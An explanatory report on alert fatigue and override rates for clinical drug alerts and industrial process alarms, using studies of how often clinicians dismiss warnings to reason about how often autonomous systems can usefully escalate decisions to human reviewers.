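# Alert fatigue and override rates as evidence on how often a system can escalate to humans

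## What do alerts and alarms have to do with escalation?

Alert fatigue is a decline in how well people respond to warnings after receiving too many, or too many that do not matter. Most evidence on it comes from hospitals, where prescribing software warns doctors about risky orders and doctors go ahead with most of those orders anyway. Industrial control rooms have a similar problem with alarms from plant equipment. This evidence is now relevant to autonomous systems, from care robots to AI agents that run commands on a computer, because their designers often rely on a person to decide the hard cases. How often such a system can escalate to a person depends on how people respond to repeated requests.

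A typical override takes a few seconds. A doctor enters an order, an alert warns that the new drug interacts with one the patient already takes, the doctor selects "will monitor as recommended" from a list of reasons, and the order goes through. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* reports that this reason accounted for 44% of overrides (218 of 496) in its primary care records. A doctor who selects it may have thought about the risk and plan to watch for it, or may just want to dismiss the alert.

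Hospitals worry about the second possibility because of cases like the one in *Overriding drug alerts results in patient death*, a fictitious training exercise that CRICO, the malpractice insurer of Harvard's hospitals, wrote to illustrate common problems. A 61-year-old woman takes dofetilide, a heart-rhythm drug that can itself disturb the heartbeat. A cardiology resident orders amiodarone, which doctors should not give alongside it, and overrides the warning, then overrides warnings for two anti-nausea drugs with the same risk. The woman's heart stops, and she later dies. CRICO puts only part of the blame on the dismissed alerts. The resident had not read the chart, and the supervising doctor approved the amiodarone without knowing about the dofetilide, so the alerts were the last check left.

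### How a drug alert and a process alarm arise

Suppose a doctor orders the antibiotic trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole for a patient who already takes warfarin, which slows blood clotting. The ordering software checks the order against the patient's record and a database of rules. One rule lists this pair because patients who take both drugs are much more likely to bleed, so the software shows an alert. The doctor then cancels the order, changes it or goes ahead, and the software logs the response.

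The warning about this pair of drugs is justified. Brian Strom, a University of Pennsylvania epidemiologist quoted by Penn Medicine, called it one of the very few drug interactions shown to matter. The databases list many more. *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) reports about 3,200 different interaction and allergy alerts in use at a network of New York clinics over three and a half years.

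*Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses With a Medication-Related Clinical Decision Support* (Park, Chae and colleagues, 2022) describes one such system in the emergency department of a large hospital in Seoul. A company supplies the rules and updates them weekly to cover allergies, drug interactions, doses, age and kidney function. Over eleven months, doctors placed 374,133 medication orders and received 39,286 alerts, about one for every ten orders. Park and colleagues attribute most of the unnecessary alerts to the rules, which fire without regard to the rest of the patient's condition.

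The Seoul alerts are passive. A line of text appears beside the order, and the doctor can carry on without responding. Many hospitals use interruptive alerts, which stop the work until the doctor responds. Ignoring a passive alert and dismissing an interruptive one both count as overrides.

A process alarm starts from a measurement. On a US oil pipeline, a computer system collects readings from the line and displays them to a controller, who monitors and runs the line remotely from a control room (Code of Federal Regulations, *Definitions*, 2011). The pipeline company sets limits on safety-related readings, and an alarm alerts the controller when a reading crosses its limit. The legal definition of an alarm, which FindLaw reproduces, covers any "audible or visible means of indicating" that equipment or processes are outside those limits.

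An alarm also calls for action. The Energy Institute's *Human factors briefing note no. 2* (2011) defines it as a signal of a problem that needs the operator's attention and response. According to Step Change in Safety's *Human Factors* guidance, the operator has to notice the alarm, diagnose the cause, plan what to do and do it. The HSE, Britain's workplace safety regulator, wants every alarm to have a defined response and to leave enough time to carry it out before the plant's condition gets worse. American law goes further for pipelines and treats a controller's attention as limited. The rule in the eCFR's *Control room management* requires companies to check at least once a year that controllers have "sufficient time to analyze and react to incoming alarms", and to look every month for the points that have generated false alarms.

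A drug alert reaches a doctor who has just made a decision and wants to move on to the next patient, whereas a process alarm reaches a controller who usually hasn't decided anything yet.

### Handing a decision to a person

An escalation happens when an automated system hands a decision to a human instead of making it. Researchers in machine ethics, who try to build moral rules into software, have worked on such cases for about twenty years. *Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics* (2020) describes an early adviser for hospitals. In one example, a patient refuses an antibiotic that could save their life. One of the software's principles supports respecting the refusal, and another supports preventing harm. The software's only action is to advise the nurse to try again to change the patient's mind, and to give its reasons. The nurse can accept or ignore the advice. The developers built the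 software as a proof of concept and never tried it on a ward, so nobody knows how often nurses would have ignored its advice, or how carefully they would have read its reasons after fifty patients.

The number of cases a machine refers to humans depends on its rule for referring them. In *Responses to a Critique of Artificial Moral Agents* (2019), Susan Leigh Anderson and Michael Anderson consider a care robot whose patient wants a fourth glass of wine. They think an ethical principle that the robot has learned should settle most such conflicts. The robot contacts the doctor if she has told it to call when the patient drinks more than a set amount, and it does not pour the wine in the meantime. Under this rule, the doctor receives few calls, and only in circumstances she has chosen.

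Other researchers would have machines refer far more decisions to humans. Some hold that a machine should never act alone where people disagree about the right thing to do, according to *Implementations in Machine Ethics* (2020). The survey objects that declining to act is itself a moral choice, and that a machine that may not act delivers none of its benefits. Another objection is practical, because such disagreements come up all day long. *Virtue Ethics For Ethically Tunable Robotic Assistants* (2024) simulates a robot that reminds care home residents to take their medicine and then detects that someone has not taken it. The robot has to choose between respecting the resident's choice and protecting their health. If a home had 40 residents who each took medicine three times a day, and they missed 5% of the doses, a robot that referred every missed dose to the nurse would do so six times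 a day for this dilemma alone.

### The inference

Escalation protects the patient only if the nurse then thinks about the case. A nurse who approves whatever the robot proposes delays the action without checking it. The worry from alert research is that people who receive many requests, most of which need no action, gradually stop thinking about each one. If that is right, and if it also holds for escalated decisions, there is a limit to how often a system can usefully escalate. Past that limit, sending more cases to a person would make the system less safe, even though it would look more cautious.

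Escalating more cases can lead a human reviewer to stop fewer dangerous ones if the extra load lowers their catch rate. The catch rate is the share of escalated dangerous cases that the reviewer stops. In an invented example, a narrow rule escalates ten cases a day, four of them dangerous, to a reviewer who catches 90%. That reviewer stops 3.6 dangerous cases a day on average. A broader rule escalates a hundred cases a day, six of them dangerous. If the extra load lowers the catch rate to 50%, the reviewer stops only three. The broader rule stops more dangerous cases than the narrow one only if the catch rate stays above 60%, because 6 × 0.6 = 3.6. Applying this argument to real systems requires evidence that the catch rate falls as requests increase, and some idea of how fast.

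Override rates do not directly show how often a system can escalate to humans. AHRQ PSNet's *Alert Fatigue* (2019), a primer from the US government's patient safety site, says that most alerts from ordering systems have no clinical consequence and that clinicians should ignore them. A doctor who overrides nine alerts out of ten may therefore be exercising good judgement in all nine cases. People may also respond differently to an escalation, where the machine stops until somebody decides, than to a warning they never asked for.

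Fewer requests are not always better. Paula Hughes, aged 55, died in January 2022 after being given too much paracetamol in a medication error. The Pharmaceutical Journal's *Disabling prescribing system alerts may have led to hospital paracetamol overdose* reports that NHS England has suggested the hospital's decision to disable alerts on its prescribing system may have contributed. In the terms used above, silencing a warning lowers *d* as well as the load on the reader.

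### What the measures count

People override an alert when they go ahead without doing what it advises, and the override rate is the share of alerts shown that they override. Researchers often report this rate, probably because they can calculate it from any log. Ray, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support*, examined 22 systematic reviews and found override rates in ten of them. Only three gave figures for the appropriateness of overrides. An override is inappropriate if expert reviewers judge it to be wrong using set criteria, and they need time to read charts to do this. For *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?*, for example, reviewers marked an override as inappropriate if the two drugs together raised the patient's risk of seizures or a sharp fall in blood pressure.

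Reflexive dismissal means closing or approving a request without weighing its content. Newton, Bamgboje-Ayodele and colleagues (2026), in *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals*, interviewed 20 junior doctors in Australia, one of whom described the process as "it's an ECG one, cancel, it's an ACD one, cancel". A reflexive dismissal can easily be correct, since most alerts need no action, and a carefully considered override can still be wrong.

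Alert fatigue is a popular concept, but only one of the 22 reviews said how to measure it, and that review used the number of alerts as a proxy. Ray and colleagues propose measuring it as a sustained fall in the rate of appropriate responses from an earlier baseline, after accounting for other causes. By that definition, an alert that doctors have overridden 95% of the time since it was introduced may be a bad alert, but it has not caused fatigue.

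A false alarm is an alert or alarm that goes off when there is no real problem. In a plant, a faulty sensor might cause one. In a hospital, an alert is often true but useless, as when it warns that two drugs interact but the patient has taken both for years without harm. Ancker and colleagues treat such uninformative alerts as closely related to false alarms.

The positive predictive value is the share of alerts that point to a real problem. It can be very low even when the rules look accurate. Suppose doctors place 1,000 orders, ten of them dangerous, and the software flags all ten along with 90 of the 990 safe ones. It has wrongly flagged only 9% of the safe orders, but 90 of its 100 alerts are false, so the positive predictive value is 10%. When dangerous orders are rare, even a small error rate on the safe ones can produce more false alerts than true ones.

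In the table, the first two of three imaginary physicians receive those same 100 alerts. The third uses better software, with a positive predictive value of 40%.

| | Physician A | Physician B | Physician C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alerts shown | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Dangerous orders stopped | 9 | 1 | 20 |
| Dangerous orders overridden | 1 | 9 | 20 |
| Safe orders overridden | 89 | 81 | 50 |
| Safe orders changed needlessly | 1 | 9 | 10 |
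| Override rate | 90% | 90% | 70% |
| Positive predictive value | 10% | 10% | 40% |
| Catch rate | 90% | 10% | 50% |
| Share of overrides that are inappropriate | 1% | 10% | 29% |

A and B have the same override rate, but A stops nine of the ten dangerous orders, while B stops only one, the number expected from heeding one alert in ten at random. C has the lowest override rate and lets through the largest number of dangerous orders. Even a perfect doctor in A's position would override 90 alerts, so a 90% override rate is not by itself evidence of poor judgment. The catch rate in the table covers only orders that the software flagged, so it leaves out dangerous orders that raised no alert and that the physician was never prompted to reconsider.

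Park and colleagues' study provides data from real patients for the same calculations. They chose 20 drug alerts that doctors in Seoul often overrode, excluding interaction alerts, and had a physician, a pharmacist and a nurse review the records for 382 cases. The reviewers judged 28 alerts to be clinically relevant, a positive predictive value of 7%. The doctors heeded 13 of those 28, a catch rate of 46% if each relevant alert counts as a dangerous case, which is a generous reading. The override rate was 93%. These numbers are small, and the reviewers agreed only moderately about which alerts were relevant and less well about which responses were right.

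In the same 382 cases, whether the doctors seemed to tell relevant alerts from irrelevant ones depends on what counts as an override. The hospital's log recorded 200 alerts as overridden and 182 as heeded. Relevant alerts made up 7% of the first group and 8% of the second, so according to the log, the doctors were choosing no better than Physician B. But patients' records showed that in roughly 155 of the 182 "heeded" cases, a doctor had ordered the same drug for the same patient again within 48 hours. Once Park and colleagues counted those as overrides, relevant alerts made up 4% of the overrides and nearly half of the remaining 27 cases. The doctors were therefore telling the alerts apart, but they still overrode 15 of the 28 relevant ones.

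## How often do clinicians override drug alerts, and how often are they wrong?

Other hospitals have come close to Seoul's override rate of 93%. O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed (2025), in *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance*, reviewed 44 studies of drug interaction alerts and estimated that clinicians override 79.8% of them on average. Rates in individual studies ranged from 55.4% to 95.7%. A smaller meta-analysis, *Override rate of drug-drug interaction alerts in clinical decision support systems* (2024), combined 16 articles on the same kind of alert and estimated a rate of 90%. By the first estimate, clinicians act on about one interaction alert in five, which is twice the share implied by the second.

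Each average has a margin of error, from 73.0% to 86.7% for O'Sullivan and colleagues and from 85% to 95% for the 2024 meta-analysis. These margins apply to the average, so a particular hospital's rate can fall well outside them. The 2024 meta-analysis estimates that practically all of the variation between studies reflects real differences rather than chance (I² = 100%), so its average depends heavily on which studies it includes. Since the 2000s, researchers have quoted a range of 49% to 96% for drug safety alerts, and newer studies have hardly narrowed it.

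### Why the rates vary so much

Part of the variation comes from the kind of alert. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (2020), a Taipei Medical University review of 23 studies, lists override rates of 82% to 97% for warnings about doses and 2% to 87% for warnings that a drug is unsuitable for older patients. A hospital's overall override rate therefore depends partly on its mix of alerts.

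Override rates also vary by department. Ahn and colleagues, whose study is in the same review, found that doctors overrode 94% of interaction alerts in the emergency department and 57% on general wards. Emergency doctors may have had less time to read the alerts, or more patients for whom the interaction did not matter.

Hospitals and primary care practices also differ in which alerts they show clinicians. The primary care practices in *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* had screened out many unimportant interaction alerts, and their clinicians accepted 40% of the 24,849 that remained. But showing only severe alerts does not guarantee a low override rate. *Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system* reports that prescribers at a large teaching hospital overrode 88.2% of 38,409 alerts for "very severe" interactions between 2019 and 2021.

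Half of those very severe alerts were for taking a newer blood-thinning tablet with an injected form of heparin, which can cause serious bleeding. However, doctors often switch patients from one blood thinner to another, and software that looks back over too long a period will treat a drug the patient has just stopped as current. It then issues a severe alert for a combination the patient isn't taking.

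A few busy prescribers can also raise a hospital's override rate. *Understanding physicians' behavior toward alerts about nephrotoxic medications in outpatients* examined 4,120 renal alerts, which warn that a drug or dose may be unsafe for a patient with weak kidneys. Prescribers overrode 78.2% of them. Forty of the 584 prescribers received almost half of the alerts and overrode 90.5% of those, while the other 544 overrode 70% on average. The 40 may have grown tired of the alerts, or treated more patients whose kidney problems they already knew well.

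### How reviewers decide that an override was wrong

Reviewers use different criteria to judge overrides of different types of alert. According to *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, teams of doctors, pharmacists and nurses drew these criteria from guidelines, earlier studies and their own experience, and revised them until they agreed. For example, if a doctor overrides an alert and gives the reason "will monitor", reviewers can look for guidance that monitoring is enough for that drug combination.

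In an intensive care study by Wong and colleagues, which that review includes, the criteria covered whether the patient had taken the drug before without a reaction, what the patient's heart tracing looked like beforehand, and whether the patient was dying and receiving only comfort care. Two pharmacists judged each override separately and discussed any disagreement, and a doctor decided the cases they could not settle.

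Reviewers in these studies usually agree with each other. Agreement is measured by kappa, which is 0 when two reviewers agree no more often than chance and 1 when they always agree. The studies in the Taipei review that reported kappa had values between 0.79 and 0.97. High agreement shows that the reviewers applied the same criteria in the same way, but another hospital might use stricter or looser criteria and reach different verdicts. Reviewers also judge the order rather than the doctor's reasoning, so a doctor may have dismissed an alert by reflex even when the override was appropriate.

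O'Sullivan and colleagues found that the share of overrides that were inappropriate ranged from 3.2% to over 90%, which is even more variation than in override rates. The low figure probably comes from the teaching hospital with the very severe alerts, where pharmacists reviewed some overrides and recommended a change in 3.2% of them. This is a stricter test than checking overrides against a written criterion, because the pharmacist has to find a problem worth raising with a colleague. Prescribers accepted 79.2% of the recommendations, so most of the overrides that prompted one probably did need correcting.

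Some of the highest rates of inappropriate overrides come from very small samples. The Taipei review's table gives an appropriateness rate of 0% for interaction alerts in Rehr and colleagues' intensive care study. That figure is based on 15 overrides for which the doctors had chosen the reason "inaccurate warning", and the reviewers judged all 15 inappropriate. They judged 40 of the 48 allergy alert overrides with the same reason appropriate.

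The choice of clinicians can also affect the result. For *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?*, researchers reviewed eight randomly chosen overrides from each of the 62 clinicians with the highest override rates and judged 68% appropriate. The other 32% may overstate the rate of inappropriate overrides across the practices, because clinicians who override less might have done better. About a fifth of the inappropriate overrides put the patient at risk of serotonin syndrome, a dangerous drug reaction that can cause agitation, fever and seizures, and about a sixth risked damage to the heart.

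The share of overrides that reviewers judge appropriate varies widely by type of alert. In the outpatient study of renal alerts, they judged only 85 of 289 overrides (29%) appropriate. Most of those 85 involved a patient whose kidney function had dipped below the drug's limit only temporarily. Reviewers usually judge a much larger share of allergy alert overrides appropriate, because many records list allergies that the patient does not have or that do not apply to the drug ordered. For example, a doctor may order plain paracetamol for a patient whose listed allergy is to a tablet that combines it with an opioid.

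### What happens to 1,000 alerts

Karen Nanji led one of the largest studies of whether overrides are appropriate. It covered inpatients at a 793-bed teaching hospital, where clinicians overrode nearly 340,000 alerts in three years, according to AHRQ PSNet's *Medication-related clinical decision support alert overrides in inpatients* (2019). They overrode 73.3% of alerts about allergies, interactions and duplicate drugs. Reviewers judged about 60% of the overrides they examined to be appropriate. The share judged appropriate was 98% for duplicate drug alerts and 96.5% for allergy alerts, but only 26.4% for age alerts and 2.2% for renal alerts.

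For interaction alerts alone, the override rate was 68.2%, and 62% of the overrides were appropriate. Out of every 1,000 interaction alerts, clinicians therefore overrode about 423 appropriately and about 259 inappropriately, and heeded the other 318.

These figures also imply that clinicians caught at most 55% of dangerous cases, if each wrong override counts as a dangerous case that the clinician missed. That limit assumes that all 318 alerts they heeded pointed to a real danger, compared with the 259 they wrongly overrode. Nobody reviewed the heeded alerts, and some were probably unnecessary, so the true rate is probably lower.

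Nanji's earlier study covered outpatients. It included 157,483 alerts on about two million orders, or one for every 13 orders, according to the National Academy of Medicine's *Overrides of medication-related clinical decision support alerts in outpatients*. Clinicians overrode 82,889 (53%) of the alerts, according to HealthExec's *Study*. Reviewers judged about half of the overrides appropriate.

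Wong and colleagues did two studies in the intensive care units of Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston. The earlier one used records from 2009 to 2011, when the hospital ran ordering software its own staff had built and refined. The later one ran from July 2016 to April 2017, after the hospital had moved to a commercial system. In the later study, doctors and other staff received 24,231 alerts of five types and overrode 88.5% of them. Reviewers examined 2,448 of these overrides and judged 81.6% appropriate.

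The table applies the same calculation to both pairs of studies, using rates from the Taipei review.

| Per 1,000 alerts | Overridden | Rightly | Wrongly | Highest possible catch rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inpatients, interactions (Nanji) | 682 | 423 | 259 | 55% |
| Outpatients, allergies (Nanji) | 774 | 712 | 62 | 78% |
| Outpatients, renal (Nanji) | 780 | 94 | 686 | 24% |
| Intensive care 2009–2011, interactions (Wong) | 563 | 473 | 90 | 83% |
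| Intensive care 2016–2017, interactions (Wong) | 919 | 754 | 165 | 33% |
| Intensive care 2009–2011, renal (Wong) | 744 | 201 | 543 | 32% |
| Intensive care 2016–2017, renal (Wong) | 971 | 850 | 121 | 19% |
| Intensive care 2016–2017, unsuitable for older patients (Wong) | 23 | 3 | 20 | 98% |

These numbers are rough, because they combine an override rate for all alerts of a type with reviewers' verdicts on a sample, and because Wong and colleagues chose alerts they thought were important or common in intensive care.

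Outpatient clinicians overrode allergy and renal alerts at nearly the same rate, but they were right to do so in about 92% of allergy overrides and 12% of renal overrides.

The share of overrides that are inappropriate can be misleading. In the later intensive care study, 86% of the overrides of alerts about drugs unsuitable for older patients were wrong, the highest share for any alert type. But staff heeded almost all of these alerts, so the reviewers had only 21 overrides to judge. When an alert is nearly always right, the few overrides are likely to be mistakes. Only 12.5% of the renal overrides were wrong, but staff overrode renal alerts so much more often that they made about six times as many wrong overrides per 1,000 alerts of each type.

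The two intensive care studies also show how much the results depend on the software. The share of renal overrides that reviewers judged appropriate rose from 27% in the first study to 87.5% in the second. Doctors are unlikely to have become that much better at judging kidney problems. The commercial system raised renal alerts for potassium and magnesium supplements, which the hospital's old software did not, and those supplements accounted for half of the renal overrides that the reviewers examined. Wong and colleagues considered these alerts clinically insignificant, so doctors could safely ignore them, which raised the share of overrides judged appropriate.

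The number of wrong overrides may not have fallen. The hospital's alerts increased about fivefold after the switch. If renal alerts grew at the same rate, there were 5,000 for every 1,000 before, and wrong overrides rose from about 540 to about 600.

In a study published in 2021, clinicians overrode all of about 42,000 renal alerts. This is the one case in which we can infer the catch rate from the override rate. If any of those alerts pointed to a real danger, the clinicians did not catch it when they placed the order, although they may have lowered the dose or stopped the drug later.

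### Harm after an override

An inappropriate override may not harm the patient, so Wong and colleagues examined what happened to patients in their later study. The patient received the drug in 1,636 of the 2,448 cases. Reviewers who did not know whether the override had been appropriate then checked the chart for an adverse drug event, meaning an injury from the drug.

The researchers found 56 adverse events, with a rate of 16.5 per 100 inappropriate overrides and 2.7 per 100 appropriate ones. After adjusting for age, sex and how ill the patient was, they estimated that the odds of an adverse event were about six times as high after an inappropriate override as after an appropriate one.

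One patient who took ritonavir, an HIV drug, arrived with an abnormal heart tracing. Doctors gave the patient quetiapine for agitation and overrode an alert to add trazodone, an antidepressant. The patient's heart stopped, and they died a few days later. The reviewers concluded that the override might have contributed.

The sixfold figure probably overstates the danger. The reviewers were certain that the drug was the cause in only four of the 56 events. Most of the events were changes on a heart tracing, because the study counted any QTc interval (a measure of how long the heart takes to reset between beats) above 500 milliseconds as an adverse event. The reviewers had also used the patient's earlier QTc to help decide whether the override was appropriate. If a patient starts with a long QTc, the override is more likely to be judged inappropriate and the patient is more likely to exceed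 500 milliseconds afterwards, even if the new drug has no effect. The patient who died already had a QTc of 535 milliseconds on admission.

Still, other studies had similar results. Five of the 23 studies in the Taipei review looked for adverse events, and all five found more of them after inappropriate overrides. These results suggest that clinicians sometimes override alerts that matter.

### Whether interaction alerts help patients

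Hospitals install alerts to prevent harm, so the most useful studies compare patients whose doctors see the alerts with patients whose doctors do not. Few such studies exist. Holbrook, Silva and colleagues (*Effect of electronic drug-drug interaction alerts on patient and clinician outcomes*, 2025) searched for studies published from 1990 to the end of 2024 and found seven randomised trials and one cohort study, with a total of 43,413 patients.

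Alerts changed what doctors prescribed. The odds of the desired change were about twice as high with alerts, although the margin of error ran from almost no effect to a fourfold increase. The benefit to patients was much less clear. The odds of the harmful interactions the alerts targeted were 14% lower, but the margin of error ran from 44% lower to 34% higher. Deaths were rare, at 0.14% with alerts and 0.07% without, and the difference could easily be chance. In one study, patients whose doctors saw alerts went home three hours sooner.

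Baysari, Li and colleagues, in *The impact of drug-drug interaction alerts on drug-drug interactions and patient harms*, compared five Australian hospitals that were replacing paper charts with electronic ones, only two of which turned interaction alerts on. Pharmacists read more than 2,000 patient charts from the six months before and the six months after the change. The alerts made no significant difference to the number of clinically relevant interactions or to the number of patients harmed.

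The hospitals were not a random sample, and nobody assigned them to have alerts on or off. Melissa Baysari, who led the study, says in Australian Pharmacist's *Are pop-ups doing more harm than good?* that her team struggled to find hospitals willing to leave the alerts off because "everyone assumed the alerts were effective". She now advises hospitals not to turn interaction alerts on unless they have smarter software to choose which to show.

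The Australian charts also give a rough idea of how many alerts doctors should override. In the three hospitals without alerts, pharmacists judged 27% of potential interactions to be clinically relevant, after considering factors such as the dose and the patient's kidney function. If software had raised an alert for every potential interaction, a doctor who acted only on the relevant ones would have overridden 73%, close to the 79.8% average that O'Sullivan and colleagues found. The 73% is a conservative estimate, because doctors can often deal with a relevant interaction by monitoring the patient, which the software would log as an override.

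The evidence is more favourable for drug alerts as a whole, which also cover doses, allergies and kidney function. *Computerized Clinical Decision Support To Prevent Medication Errors and Adverse Drug Events*, a review of 33 articles by the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ), found moderately strong evidence that ordering systems with such alerts reduce medication errors, and weak evidence that they prevent injuries. Much of the early success came from hospitals that had built their own software and adjusted it to their patients. One early trial found a 55% reduction in serious errors reaching patients. Since then, most American hospitals have bought ready-made systems that fit their patients less well. AHRQ could not say whether the benefits outweigh the harms, because researchers usually measure them in different studies.

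Trials could easily miss a modest benefit from interaction alerts. Of the 37,229 potential interactions that Baysari and colleagues identified, 200 harmed a patient, or about five in every 1,000. If software raised an alert for each of 1,000 such interactions and doctors heeded 200 at random, they would prevent about one of the five harms, a reduction of 20%. That is well within the margin of error in Holbrook and colleagues' review, so the trials cannot distinguish it from no effect.

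But the trials make a large benefit unlikely. If doctors picked out the dangerous alerts well, they could heed the same 200 and prevent at least four of the five harms, or 80%. The largest reduction within the margin of error is 44%. So either doctors override many of the alerts that matter, or acting on an alert often fails to prevent the harm, or many harmful interactions never raise an alert. The override studies support the first explanation, since every study that looked for harm found more of it after inappropriate overrides, but no trial has measured how much each explanation contributes.

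## How can a considered override be told from a reflexive one?

A doctor who reads every alert can have the same override rate as one who clicks through nearly all of them unread. For example, at the teaching hospital that showed only very severe interaction alerts, doctors overrode more than 90% of two common types. The pharmacists who reviewed the orders afterwards did the same, according to *Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system*. One type was the outdated blood-thinner warning, which a careful reader had good reason to override.

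The log behind an override rate may also not show what the doctor was thinking. *Physicians' responses to computerized drug interaction alerts with password overrides* describes a hospital where doctors needed a pharmacist's password to prescribe certain forbidden combinations. Some doctors clicked "cancel" because they thought it would dismiss the alert, found their order gone, and entered it again. Others cancelled on purpose, thought it over and then reordered the same drugs. Both groups left the same record, a cancelled order followed by a repeat. The log held 1,449 alerts for the year, 531 after the researchers merged repeats from the same day, and 170 after they also merged repeats across a patient's visits.

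### A fall from a baseline

Only one of the 22 reviews that Ray and colleagues examined included a measure of alert fatigue, and that measure was the number of alerts. A doctor might receive many alerts and still read them all.

Ray and colleagues propose instead measuring whether the share of appropriate responses falls over time. Reviewers would judge whether each response in a sample was appropriate, including both overrides and heeded alerts, and repeat the review later. The fall has to be statistically significant and lasting, because a busy winter could lower the share for a few weeks. Its size would show how bad the fatigue is.

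Judging whether overrides were appropriate takes the most work, but a rise in overrides is hard to interpret without it. *Clinical Decision Support Systems for Drug Allergy Checking* cites a study of two large academic medical centres where overrides of allergy alerts rose from 83.3% in 2004 to 87.6% in 2013. The doctors may have grown tired of the alerts, or patients' allergy lists may have filled up with entries that did not matter, in which case the doctors were right to override more.

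Ray and colleagues call their proposal hypothetical and say it still needs testing. When most alerts are irrelevant, a doctor's score can also stay high after she stops reading them. Suppose she receives 100 alerts, ten of them for dangerous orders. At first she stops nine of the ten and needlessly changes one safe order, so 98 of her responses are appropriate. A year later she receives the same mix of alerts and overrides them all without reading them, and 90 of her responses are still appropriate. Her score has fallen by only eight points, even though the share of dangerous orders she stops has fallen from 90% to zero.

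The score can even rise when a doctor stops reading the alerts. A more cautious doctor might stop the same nine dangerous orders but needlessly change 30 safe ones, giving 69 appropriate responses. If he then overrides every alert without reading it, his score rises to 90. Reviewers could avoid this by tracking the catch rate separately, but they would have to read about 500 charts to find 50 dangerous orders.

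### Comparing types of alert

Ray and colleagues also suggest a quicker test, which needs only the override rate for each type of alert. People who have stopped reading alerts cannot respond to their content, so they should override every type at about the same rate. If the rates differ, people are probably choosing which alerts to heed, and their mistakes come from misjudgment or badly designed alerts. Doctors with alert fatigue may need fewer and more specific alerts, but doctors who underestimate a danger may need an alert that shows its severity more clearly, and removing alerts could leave them with no warning.

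An invented example shows where this test works and where it fails. Each doctor in the table receives 100 allergy, 100 interaction and 100 renal alerts. For the first three doctors, 5 allergy alerts, 20 interaction alerts and 60 renal alerts point to a dangerous order. The fourth doctor uses different software, and 10 alerts of each type point to a dangerous order.

| Doctor | Allergy alerts overridden | Interaction alerts overridden | Renal alerts overridden | Dangerous orders stopped | What the test suggests |
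|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reads every alert | 95 | 80 | 40 | 85 of 85 | Judgment (right) |
| Closes 90% at random | 90 | 90 | 90 | about 9 of 85 | Fatigue (right) |
| Reads only the alert's title | 95 | 80 | 40 | about 40 of 85 | Judgment (wrong) |
| Reads every alert, different software | 90 | 90 | 90 | 30 of 30 | Fatigue (wrong) |

The doctor who reads only alert titles knows that renal alerts are often right, so he heeds 60 of them without checking whether those 60 are the right ones to heed. His override rates match the perfect reader's, but he misses more than half of the dangerous orders. The doctor with different software reads every alert, but his override rates make him look exhausted because all three types of alert are equally unreliable.

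Real data can also suggest either misjudgment or fatigue. Ray and colleagues take their example from Nanji's outpatient study, where clinicians overrode 53% of alerts overall but, according to HealthExec, 85% of suggestions to substitute a preferred drug. The rate clearly varied by alert type, and Ray and colleagues think the clinicians may have misjudged some alerts rather than tired of them. But a researcher who looked only at the allergy and renal alerts, which the clinicians overrode at almost the same rate, would suspect fatigue.

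Comparing relevant and irrelevant alerts of the same type is more informative, because a doctor can only tell them apart by reading them or by knowing the patient. But this comparison requires chart review, which the quicker test was meant to avoid.

### Time before dismissal

Dwell time is how long an alert stays open before the user closes it, and software can easily record it for every alert. *Evaluating the Impact of Interruptive Alerts within a Health System* (2019) covers 1.2 million pop-up alerts that 3,796 doctors and other prescribers received at Duke University's hospitals and clinics over 17 months. The prescribers closed 67% of inpatient alerts and 39% of outpatient alerts in under three seconds. A typical reader, at about four words a second, can read about a dozen words in three seconds.

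Duke's alerts differ from those in the override studies. The researchers left out interaction alerts, which they could not time accurately, and many of the rest were about missing data or billing. Clinicians kept patient safety alerts open for a median of 5.2 seconds, twice as long as the others. They may have read the safety alerts more carefully, but these alerts were also rarer and more often required typing or a changed order. Inpatient alerts that took one click to close stayed open for just over two seconds, while those that required a written or selected reply stayed open for about seven, so some of the extra time on safety alerts was spent responding.

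People also get faster as they learn an alert's contents. When Duke introduced a new alert about high blood pressure, the median time fell from ten seconds to six by the third month. In *Habit and Automaticity in Medical Alert Override*, Wang, Goh and colleagues (2022) followed another new alert at a hospital campus in Singapore from its first day. It prompted doctors to consider whether a patient with a long-term urinary catheter still needed it. Doctors dismissed 91.2% of the 66,049 alerts. They dismissed 72.5% of them in under three seconds and 13% in under one second. The average response time fell from 5.9 seconds at a doctor's first alert to 2.4 seconds at the sixtieth.

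A doctor who dismisses the catheter alert in one second hasn't read it that time, since one of its sentences alone has 18 words, but may already have thought about the catheter. A doctor who has seen the alert 59 times doesn't need to read it again. The alert also came back every time a doctor opened the patient's record, until somebody ordered the catheter's removal or gave a reason for keeping it. A doctor could therefore have decided on Monday that the catheter should stay, not recorded the decision, and closed the same alert in a second on Tuesday.

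Wang and colleagues also tried to measure habit itself. They gave each doctor a habit strength, *H*, which starts at 0 and changes after every alert:

*H*(new) = *H*(old) + α × (*a* − *H*(old))

Here *a* is 1 if the doctor dismissed the alert and 0 if not, and α sets how fast habits form. If α is 0.1, ten dismissals in a row raise *H* from 0 to 0.65. An increase of one standard deviation in *H* raised the odds of dismissing the next alert by 64% to 81%, depending on α. This fits the idea that dismissing alerts becomes a habit. However, *H* depends only on past responses, so a doctor who considers each of ten catheters, rightly leaves them all in place and dismisses the alerts also reaches an *H* of 0.65.

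To find out whether faster responses are worse, researchers need alerts with known right answers. In *An experimental investigation of the impact of alert frequency and relevance*, Baysari, Zheng and colleagues asked 127 university students to enter 60 made-up prescriptions in real hospital software. The students saw alerts on 10%, 50% or 80% of the orders. Everyone then entered the same 20 orders with the same ten alerts, half of which pointed to a real error.

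Students who had seen few alerts spent a median of 15.6 seconds on each of these ten, compared with 10.8 and 10.2 seconds for the other two groups. Yet the three groups gave the right response about equally often (87%, 91% and 86%), and the time a student spent on an alert did not predict whether the response was right. Baysari and colleagues think the students learned that reading alerts was not worth the effort, because nobody told them when they were wrong. The results are equally consistent with students learning where to look. The session was also short and the alerts were fairly easy, so the results are weak evidence of how a doctor in the third year of using a system would behave.

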